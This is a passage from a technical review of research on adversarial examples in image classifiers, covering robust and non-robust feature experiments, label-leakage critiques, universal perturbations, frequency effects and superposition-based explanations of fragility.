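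### Images rebuilt from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues designed the first altered set, the robust training set, to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses.

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and record its activations g(x) in the representation layer.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
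4. Adjust the pixels of this other image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x).
5. Store the result with the label y.

Gradient descent starts from a randomly chosen image so that, on average, the unwanted features don't predict the label y. Any pattern it leaves unchanged comes from an image whose class is unrelated to y. This works only if matching the activations doesn't change the unwanted features, which Ilyas and colleagues assumed but could not enforce.

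The non-robust training set comes from the same procedure, but with an ordinarily trained network in step 1. Small changes are enough to match that network's activations, so the rebuilt image still looks like the random starting image, and its label usually seems wrong to a person. The table shows how networks trained on each set did on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
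|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set produced a partly robust network, although nothing in the procedure penalised fragility, so the data must be part of the cause. Clean accuracy was ten points lower than with the original images, but the missing non-robust features do not explain the whole drop. The network trained on the non-robust set also lost almost eight points, so rebuilding the images probably lowers accuracy too. Training on either set alone gave an accuracy above 85%, which suggests that robust and non-robust features carry much of the same information.

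Training on the robust set produces a much less robust network than adversarial training does. To explain part of the gap, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the network trained on the robust set, using three sets of images and a budget of 0.25. Its accuracy under attack was 77% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62% on new images rebuilt in the same way, and 48% on the original test images. About half of the drop therefore comes from poor generalisation and half from the difference between rebuilt and real photographs.

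Robust accuracy was lower in later, harsher tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack to attack networks trained on their own version of the robust set. Robust accuracy was 18.9% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original figure, but only 12.4% for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust accuracy and a network trained on the robust set had 2.0%. The size of the budget partly explains the low result, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the budget in the original experiment.

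Robustness also depended on how the new network was trained. Li and colleagues found that random flips, crops and colour changes during training raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 8.2% to 20.8%, while clean accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 82.5%. The results with the robust set therefore show only that changing the data alone can make a network less fragile. Nobody has shown that it can make one reliably robust.

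### Images relabelled as another class

For the other two sets, Ilyas and colleagues left each picture looking almost exactly as it was and changed its label.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way. This is the source network.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the fixed version, t is always the next class in the list, so that every bird becomes a "cat" and every deer a "dog".
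3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (3 for Restricted ImageNet), so that the source network classifies the image as t.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t.

To a person, every image in the fixed-label set looks mislabelled. A network that learned to match these labels to what the pictures show would call a bird a cat and get almost every original test image wrong. The networks trained on this set did far better on those images.

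| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the groups contain different numbers of classes. By the class ranges that Ilyas and colleagues list, 118 of the 203 underlying ImageNet classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% unless the test set was rebalanced. Training on the fixed-label set would not encourage that answer, since its dog pictures are labeled "cat". The two CIFAR-10 networks also scored well above chance on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers collected later, with 55% and 44%.

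The same experiment may explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. If independently trained networks learn the same faint patterns, a perturbation that alters those patterns should affect all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design. The better an architecture then did on the original test images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. This trend matches the prediction, but it is based on only five data points.

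### Robust features can leak into random labels

In the random version, but not the fixed one, small perturbations can leak robust evidence into the training set. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with their robust cat-and-dog feature, which has a value of +1 or −1 that an attack can change by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the label before the attack. The attack then moves it slightly towards the assigned label in every image, which raises the correlation to 0.1. Although this signal is weak, a classifier that gives the feature even a slight positive weight will classify every clean cat and dog correctly.

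With fixed labels, this can't happen. If cats are labeled "dog" and dogs are labeled "cat", this feature's correlation with the label is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. Whatever a network learns from the feature will mislead it on the original test images, so any success on those images must come from features that the attack reversed.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect. He took ten features from a robust linear model of CIFAR-10, for which one can prove how much a change of ℓ2 length 0.25 matters, and trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only these features. On the original test images, it scored 23.5% after training on random labels and 6.81% after training on fixed labels. The second score is below chance, as one would expect from features that point to the wrong class. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues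 report that figure for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, which makes the leaked share larger. This share is also a lower bound, since non-linear robust features might carry more.

An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They rebuilt both relabelled sets with an adversarially trained source network, whose predictions small perturbations seldom change. A network trained on the random version still scored 25.2%, close to Goh's figure, probably because of leakage. A network trained on the fixed version scored 5.8% on the original test labels and 65.5% when those labels were shifted to the next class, so it had learned to recognize what the pictures showed but gave it the shifted labels. With the ordinary source network, the figures were 43.7% on the original labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, so in that experiment the faint patterns affected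 the new network's predictions more than the visible content did.

### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

If adversarial examples work by altering patterns that predict the class, every set of them should be good training material. Nakkiran constructed a set that was not. His attack searches for a perturbation with a low value of

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, t the target class, y the true class, and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The left-hand term pushes f towards the wrong answer. The average keeps the other ten on the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD and with his own attack. Both fooled the network under attack at least 98% of the time.

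| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after relearning, true labels | Accuracy after relearning, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network and almost no others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. He concluded that some adversarial examples are bugs specific to one network, and that ordinary PGD happens to find the ones that involve features. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and added that his result fits their own trend line, since networks learn nothing useful from examples that don't transfer.

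Keeping the other ten networks' predictions correct may strengthen the features of the true class as well as leave out those of the target class. This complicates the result, because the stronger features may partly explain why the new network learned the shifted labels so well.

Nakkiran also trained a network on ordinary adversarial examples made with PGD. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it did better on the shifted labels than on the true ones, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Nakkiran used a smaller network, different budgets and only ten attack steps. Networks can evidently learn the faint patterns even when the visible content is misleading, but whether they rely more on those patterns or on the visible content depends on the set-up.

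Crawford and colleagues reproduced the failure to relearn and found that the two kinds of example also respond differently to the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95% of the time. Examples built to avoid transfer kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% went back to their original class. Bugs also occurred without a special construction, mainly at small budgets. Many successful PGD attacks with very small budgets were specific to one network, while most attacks with larger budgets altered shared features.

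Nakkiran's task of telling black images from white ones shows how such a bug can arise. The training images have noisy pixels, and some have wrong labels. The classifier is robust after one pass through the training data. It becomes fragile with further training, as the network bends its boundary around individual noisy images to fit their wrong labels. This happens only when both the pixels and the labels are noisy. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the example also supports their view that the data matter, since the same network is robust when it trains on clean labels.

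### Learning from a network's own mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations are needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, had it label the training images, and discarded every image it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images, all unperturbed and mislabelled, reached 49.7% on the original test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

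Wallace explains the results from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled sets as a case of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs. Even wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. He also gave an example with 32 random points in the plane and random labels. A network trained on adversarial versions of these points, with the wrong labels, gave the original label for 23 of them.

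Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment can't be copying the source network's weights, because it works across architectures. It transfers features, and a new network could not do well on fresh photographs unless those features predicted the class. They also noted that a new network learns nothing from Nakkiran's perturbed images, even though the labels match the attacked network's answers just as well. This reply answers most of the objection. The 32 points don't contradict it, because Wallace checked only the points that the first network had memorised, while Ilyas and colleagues used test images that neither network had seen. But Wallace was right that success in relearning doesn't by itself show that the learned features are non-robust. A network could learn perfectly robust features, such as a green background, from his mislabelled photographs, and the fixed labels are needed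 to exclude that possibility.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a geometric explanation that does not rely on predictive features. In this model, natural images lie on a thin sheet in the space of all possible images, and a network's decision boundary runs close to the sheet, dipping just below cat images and rising just above guacamole images. An attack moves cat images down through the boundary and guacamole images up through it. A new network trained on the moved images, with their new labels, would draw its boundary in about the same place and so classify the original images correctly. This explanation is coherent, but it assumes that the new boundary keeps the same short distance from the images the new network was trained on. It also has trouble accounting for Nakkiran's perturbations, which cross the first network's boundary too.

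Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that relearning must work in a simple case. They studied a network with one hidden layer and training images xₙ that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with labels yₙ of +1 or −1. After long training, such a network classifies an image z by the sign of a weighted sum,

Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

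where ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how similar z is to a training image and the λₙ are positive weights. The most effective ℓ2 perturbation towards a label t is then

η = ε · t · Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖

The perturbation is a faint copy of the sum of all the positive images minus the sum of all the negative ones, so it carries information about both classes even if it looks like noise. When a second network trains on N perturbed images with random labels, the visible content largely cancels out because it matches the label only about half the time. The perturbation always matches the label, so its contribution builds up. For most test images, its advantage over the visible content grows like √N.

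The proof allows only perturbations that shrink as the training set grows, but people don't shrink them this way in these experiments. It also doesn't specify whether the copied pattern is robust, so it covers both leakage and non-robust features. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) extends the theory to wide networks and more general data.

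The effect varied widely in experiments by Kumano and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations, they measured 77.1% accuracy with random labels and 42.8% with fixed ones. On handwritten digits with ℓ∞ perturbations, accuracy was 89.1% with random labels and 10.3% with fixed ones, so the effect almost disappeared with fixed labels. They also added perturbations to pure noise, so that nothing in the underlying image could help. Networks trained on these images reached about 30% accuracy on digits and on clothing, but stayed at chance on CIFAR-10.

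### Learners that don't use labels

All these networks learned by supervised training, in which the label drives everything the network picks up. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help other kinds of learner. They rebuilt robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in the manner of Ilyas and colleagues, and trained four kinds of network on them:

- A supervised network learns to predict the label.
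- A contrastive network learns to give two distorted copies of one picture similar activations, and different pictures different ones.
- A masked-image network learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture.
- A diffusion network learns to remove added noise.

Only the supervised network sees labels while it learns its features. For the others, Li and colleagues froze the network after training and trained a linear classifier on its activations. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with natural images and took the lowest of the four ratios. This relative usefulness was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they report 0.672 and 0.134, although the ratio for the supervised network was 0.645 with non-robust features. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning and are not really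 useful.

The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Li and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, building non-robust sets from the three networks trained without labels. When the images started as noise, a contrastive learner trained on the contrastive network's set reached 60.0% accuracy, while a supervised learner reached 18.7%. On the diffusion network's set, a diffusion learner reached 31.1% and no other learner exceeded 18.1%. Each method, including supervised learning, therefore finds faint patterns that the others mostly miss. But if those patterns were not real, no learner should be able to use them to classify natural images.

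The design also works against non-robust features. In a non-robust image, the visible content comes from one picture and the label from another. A network trained to fill in missing patches will mostly learn the visible content, since that makes up nearly all of the pixels, so a classifier later trained on top of it gets little information about the label. The classifier would therefore be expected to score low even if the faint patterns predict the class well.

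How well attacks transfer also depends on the training method. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. The separation is only partial, however. A classifier built on a contrastive network had 78.5% accuracy on clean images and 70.3% when the attack targeted the full contrastive loss. Simplifying that loss so that the attack only pushed the activations away from their original values lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

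Training on the robust set did not make the label-free learners robust either. When the images were rebuilt from a supervised network that was robust to ℓ∞ attacks, the contrastive learner had 0.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the masked-image learner had 2.7%. The supervised learner had only 3.5% in this version of the test, so the weakness comes mostly from the set itself. Non-robust features help a supervised classifier on natural images, and it could lose accuracy without them.

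### From usable features to used ones

The fixed-label experiment is evidence that an ordinary classifier's answers depend on faint patterns, because the attack changed the answers by altering those patterns. It is also evidence that some of these patterns predict the class in natural photographs, because a new network learned them and then classified such photographs well.

The experiment does not show how much of the ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from non-robust features. The new network's 43.7% is not a share of the ordinary classifier's 95.3%, because the accuracies of separate groups of features can't be added or subtracted. In the removal example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, the weak features alone gave 99.9% and the strong one alone gave 95%. The new network was also trained on images whose visible content pointed to the wrong class. In ordinary data, both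 the visible content and the non-robust features agree with the label, and a network may weigh them differently.

This experiment also does not show whether the faint patterns are artefacts of the dataset or parts of the object. Measuring what a classifier would lose without these patterns requires the opposite experiment, in which training discourages the use of non-robust features and leaves everything else in place.

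### Both experiments on medical images

In 2026, Mouton and colleagues ran both experiments side by side on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (slices from CT scans) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound images). All the images were 32 by 32 pixels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that common diagnoses don't dominate.

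To test non-robust features alone, Mouton and colleagues followed the random-label procedure with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, using only images that the source network had classified correctly. The new networks performed better than chance on all five datasets, reaching 59.2% on PathMNIST (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST (chance is 50%). Leakage could account for part of this accuracy, since they did not run a fixed-label version to rule it out. PneumoniaMNIST may be an exception because it has only two classes. If the target always differed from the true class, each class had a fixed target label, and a network that relied on robust features would predict the wrong class.

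To discourage non-robust features, they trained other networks with TRADES at the same budget. These networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their clean accuracy was 2 to 12 points lower than that of ordinary networks. It fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OctMNIST. Doubling the budget lowered clean accuracy slightly further. Part of this drop may not come from losing useful features, because adversarial training is also a harder problem for a network of the same size. Careless tuning is an unlikely explanation, since they searched extensively over training settings.

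The order reversed on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with blur, noise, altered contrast, compression and similar damage. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.9% on PathMNIST and 27.7% on OctMNIST, while the adversarially trained network kept 45.8% and 60.9%. Robust training gave the better result on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Networks trained only on non-robust features mostly dropped to just above chance, though they still did well on PneumoniaMNIST.

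A hospital that changes its scanner could therefore lose more from non-robust features than it had gained from them, though Mouton and colleagues tested only artificially damaged images, not images from other hospitals. They also did not train the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy images, which might have narrowed the gap with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

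## Measurements of what trained classifiers respond to

Training on altered images shows which patterns a network can learn from, but finding out which patterns a trained classifier responds to, and how it stores them, requires testing the classifier itself. This matters for removal because deleting a fragile feature reduces clean accuracy less if the feature is separate from others than if it shares a pattern or a unit with a feature worth keeping.

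### Non-robust features inside recognisable patterns

Ilyas and colleagues treated robust and non-robust features as two separate groups. Springer and colleagues proposed instead that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the larger patterns that robust features respond to. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9, a low-resolution version of Restricted ImageNet.

Their test runs a classifier that should have learned only non-robust features on images that should contain only robust ones. They trained the classifier on perturbed images with random labels, and rebuilt the test photographs from the activations of an adversarially trained network. If the two groups of features responded to unrelated patterns, the classifier would score at chance on the rebuilt images. To control for leakage, they also trained a classifier on fixed labels, which should score below chance unless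 the two groups share patterns.

| Training | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, rebuilt | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 69.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 46.8% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 28.6% |
| Perturbed, fixed labels | 21.9% | 14.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |

The rebuilt images in the table come from a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%, so the fixed-label classifier beat it by about four points, and by one to three points with other budgets. These margins are small, but the robust evidence worked against the classifier, so they probably underestimate how much the shared patterns contribute.

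The margins over chance look larger on ImageNet-9 because Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%. But uneven groups may make these margins as hard to interpret as the earlier Restricted ImageNet results.

The rebuilt images may also contain some fragile patterns, as the results of Crawford and colleagues suggest, and a classifier could recognise one of these even if it isn't part of a larger shape. The experiment also doesn't show where in the picture the shared patterns are, so the dog's nose and the cat's whiskers are only illustrations. But it is evidence against a complete separation of the two groups. Entanglement is unlikely to be the full explanation either, since the random-label classifier lost half its accuracy on the rebuilt images. Springer and colleagues expect ordinary networks to use some artefacts of the dataset as well.

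They also asked whether independently trained networks share robust features more than non-robust ones. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of images rebuilt from another ordinary network, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust one, trained with a budget of 1/16. This comparison is not quite fair, because an image rebuilt from an ordinary network still looks like the random photograph it started from, which biases the classification toward a wrong answer. In their transfer experiment, which avoids this problem, targeted perturbations made on a slightly robust network fooled other architectures far more often than perturbations of the same size made on an ordinary network.

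### One perturbation for many images

An ordinary adversarial perturbation is made for a single image. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that alters the classification of many different images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared the two kinds on ten groups of ImageNet classes, mostly with an ℓ2 budget of 6. To make a universal perturbation δ for a target class t, they used gradient descent to minimise

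average over K images of L(f(x + δ), t)

With K = 1 this is the ordinary targeted attack.

An ordinary perturbation looks like noise when magnified, but many universal ones contain recognisable shapes, such as a cat's head or the outline of a car. Park and colleagues checked whether the network responds to these shapes. They cut 64 random patches out of a perturbation, scaled them to equal strength and added each one separately to test images. The patches that most often made the network predict the target class also looked most like that class.

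Universal perturbations also keep some of their effect when shifted horizontally or vertically, while the effect of ordinary ones drops to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues explain in their appendix that this tolerance follows from universality. A shifted photograph is still a normal photograph, so a universal perturbation should work on it too. Shifting the photograph and the perturbation back together gives the original photograph with a shifted perturbation, and a network that mostly ignores position will give the same answer as before. The tolerance is therefore little evidence of resemblance to human vision, although Park and colleagues describe it as a human-aligned property.

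Despite their recognisable shapes, universal perturbations were worse training material than ordinary ones when Park and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with both. The new network reached 74.5% accuracy on the original test images after training on ordinary perturbations and 23.2% after training on universal ones, where chance is 10%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 64.3% and 23.3%. Using a greater variety of universal perturbations helped only slightly.

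Accuracy fell as the number of images sharing each perturbation, K, increased. It was between 57% and 61% for K from 2 to 8, 34.3% for K = 16 and 19.1% for K = 256. Recognisable shapes became clear only from about K = 64, after most of the useful signal had gone. Sharing a perturbation between two images lowered accuracy more than halving its budget did. Pairs at the full budget gave 57.1%, while ordinary perturbations at half the budget gave 76.6%. A likely reason is that the fragile patterns a perturbation can exploit differ between photographs, and few of them work on every photograph.

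With accuracies this low, leaked robust features could explain the whole effect. Park and colleagues tested this with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Random labels gave 26.5% accuracy, and fixed labels still gave 19.1%. A linear classifier trained on the same random-label images, using only a robust network's features, reached 22.3%, which is close enough to 26.5% to suggest considerable leakage in the random-label version. But leakage can't explain the fixed-label result, so universal perturbations do carry some non-robust signal.

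Another experiment multiplied a universal perturbation by increasing factors. The ordinary network responded more strongly as the factor grew, while an adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength tested. If the perturbation had worked by changing robust features, amplifying it should eventually have affected the adversarially trained network too.

A faint image of a bird's head can therefore be a non-robust feature, even though a person would recognise it once magnified. This contradicts the common assumption that non-robust features are meaningless to people. It also complicates unlearning universal perturbations one after another, because the patterns removed may be real features of the class.

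### Fine detail that people overlook

Any image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail and sharp edges. In a 2019 comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer reported that a network trained and tested on images passed through an extreme filter, which kept only high frequencies, classified 50% of them correctly among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Guessing gives 0.1%, and the filtered images looked plain grey to people.

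Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result as another case of networks learning from data that seem meaningless to people, although the detail was only faint, and raising the contrast of the filtered images made it visible. The network was trained only on filtered images, so the 50% shows how much information fine detail contains, not how much an ordinary classifier uses.

Another experiment that Hendrycks and Gilmer described comes closer to measuring which frequencies a network uses. It adds a wave of a single frequency to every test image and records the error for each frequency. An ordinary network tolerated low-frequency waves but made many mistakes with middle and high ones. Adversarial training improved tolerance of middle and high frequencies and reduced it for low ones. In fog, which mostly affects low frequencies, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. An adversarially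 trained network seems to rely on different frequencies than an ordinary one, and it is robust only to the kind of change it was trained against.

High-frequency and non-robust are different properties, even if they often go together. A sharp, high-contrast edge contains high frequencies, but a small perturbation can't erase it. A small perturbation can reverse a faint wash of colour across the whole image, even though the wash is low-frequency.

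### More features than dimensions

A rival explanation is that fragility comes from how a network stores features, rather than from the patterns in the image. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks that represent each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with m units has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more than m features by letting their directions overlap.

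Suppose feature i has value aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one. The activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and reading off feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum on the right is interference, a false signal from other features. In one example from Elhage and colleagues, a network stored five features in two dimensions, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. When one feature has the value 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31 and those for the other two are −0.81. A threshold at 0.31 removes all four false signals but also lowers the true one. This works when features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. In the example, each was absent 90% of the time.

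An attacker can change many features slightly, in a combination that natural images never produce. Suppose 100 feature directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, itself included, then add up to 100/20 = 5. An ℓ2 attacker who changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with one feature can move that feature's reading √5, or about 2.2, times as far as by changing that feature alone, an advantage that disappears without superposition.

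Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. When the features were made sparser, the network stored more of them and became easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the network store fewer features and halved the average interference. In the toy network, superposition and robustness therefore affect each other.

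Nobody knows the true features of a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few learned directions at a time. On ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. PGD attacks also raised the number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but neither measures interference. A robust network's activations could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, for example because the network discards detail.

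### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided the need to discover features by studying the final layer, where each class has a known direction w. They began with an artificial task in which each input counts as evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network had to squeeze this evidence through fewer units than there were classes. To push an input from class s to class t, the best ℓ2 attack changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to

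w_c · (w_t − w_s)

The attack would change only the evidence for s and t if the directions were at right angles, but when they overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. Perturbations found by PGD matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack that left the correct label unchanged.

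The account also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their features at the same angles, the same perturbation is most effective against both. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement by varying which inputs tended to be active together. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% with independent inputs, where each network learned its own arrangement, to 98% with strongly correlated inputs, where nearly all networks learned the same one.

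They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. For each attack, they compared its effect on the classes other than s and t with the effect predicted from the overlaps. One attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car", for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten.

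The high correlation is partly a result of the narrow layer. With two units, the network computes all ten class scores from two numbers, so any move from "truck" towards "car" must change the other scores in a nearly fixed pattern. This network also had only 58.7% clean accuracy, against 89.3% with ten units. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, provides more convincing evidence because it had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

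Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat across these bottlenecks. Even networks whose class directions barely overlapped were therefore easy to attack. Either the interference arises in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, or something else makes these networks vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

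The two explanations disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define fragility by how far an allowed change to the image can move the feature's value. For Stevinson and colleagues, fragility also depends on the network, so the same pattern could be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile otherwise. Both explanations could be true of the same classifier. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains why networks learn from perturbed and relabelled images, since the perturbations would contain mixtures of useful features. They did not test this, and the account of Ilyas and colleagues has stronger evidence on this point.

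### Which features robust training drops

If interference causes fragility, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on several architectures. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, worked out each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation, and computed an effective number of features

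F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6.

Adversarial training raised F in some networks and lowered it in others. F rose to as much as double its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, and those without it by dropping them. F depends on how well the autoencoder works, and it measures how widely activity is spread rather than how much the directions interfere. The result still counts against a general rule that robust training reduces superposition, and Shi and colleagues consider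 the role of superposition in deep networks unresolved.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) examines which features disappear when their number falls. It uses the toy network of Gorton and Lewis, but with artificial data in which 30 randomly chosen features are robust and 70 are non-robust. The values of the robust features are multiplied by 6 and those of the non-robust features by 0.2. Half of the training loss comes from clean inputs and half from inputs under a one-step ℓ2 attack, with a budget of 10% of the average input length. A feature counts as dropped if its direction vector has a length below 0.01.

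At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 non-robust features and kept all 30 robust ones. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped no features. The adversarially trained network's remaining features mostly sat in opposite pairs, which cause little harmful interference. Twenty dimensions can hold 40 features in such pairs, so the 30 robust features fit easily without the others.

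The clean split is largely a result of the data. The network is trained to reproduce its input with a squared-error loss, so a robust feature counts (6/0.2)² = 900 times as much as a non-robust one. All 70 non-robust features together make up about 0.3% of the total squared signal. Dropping them barely raises the loss, whereas the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues predict the class well and improve clean accuracy. The task has no classes, so it can't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose. The sparsity levels also come from a range chosen because adversarial training dropped more features there. The paper leaves tests on real networks to later work.

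### Clean excision or damage to other features

If robust and non-robust features were separate, a trained classifier edited to ignore one fragile pattern, without retraining, would lose only the evidence from that pattern. The toy network that kept its 30 robust features does not test this, because it was trained adversarially from the start and nobody removed the other 70 features after training.

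When features are entangled, the damage from removing one depends on where in the network it is removed. Suppose a unit responds to the texture of a dog's nose. Cutting the unit's connection to the class "dog" deprives the classifier of one piece of real evidence but leaves the feature for the whole head intact. Suppressing the response to the texture in an earlier layer could also weaken the head feature, if the network builds that feature from such parts.

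Superposition predicts that deleting one feature can damage others even when they have no pattern in common. Deleting a direction v removes the part of the activations that lies along v. Any other feature whose direction has an overlap c with v then loses a fraction c² of its own reading, which is 1% for an overlap of 0.1 and 64% for an overlap of 0.8. If the directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the average loss is 1/m. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so one deletion would reduce the other features' readings by about 0.2% on average, and deleting 50 orthogonal directions would reduce them by about 10%. The first few deletions could therefore appear harmless, and might even help by reducing interference, but a long series would weaken robust features along with the rest.

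The two accounts also differ on which classes should lose accuracy. If entanglement is responsible, removing a feature of dogs should mainly lower accuracy on classes with similar visible parts, such as cats, whereas if superposition is responsible, it should lower accuracy on whichever classes have overlapping directions. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks place "cat" close to "dog", so in practice these are often the same classes. Telling the accounts apart would require two classes that look nothing alike but whose directions overlap.

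## Comparisons between robust classifiers and human vision

Removing non-robust features would be easier to justify if the remaining features were the ones people use. The classifier might then misclassify more photographs, but for reasons a person could understand. Many researchers expect the remaining features to match the ones people use, mainly because images made with adversarially trained networks look meaningful. Experiments with human participants only partly support this.

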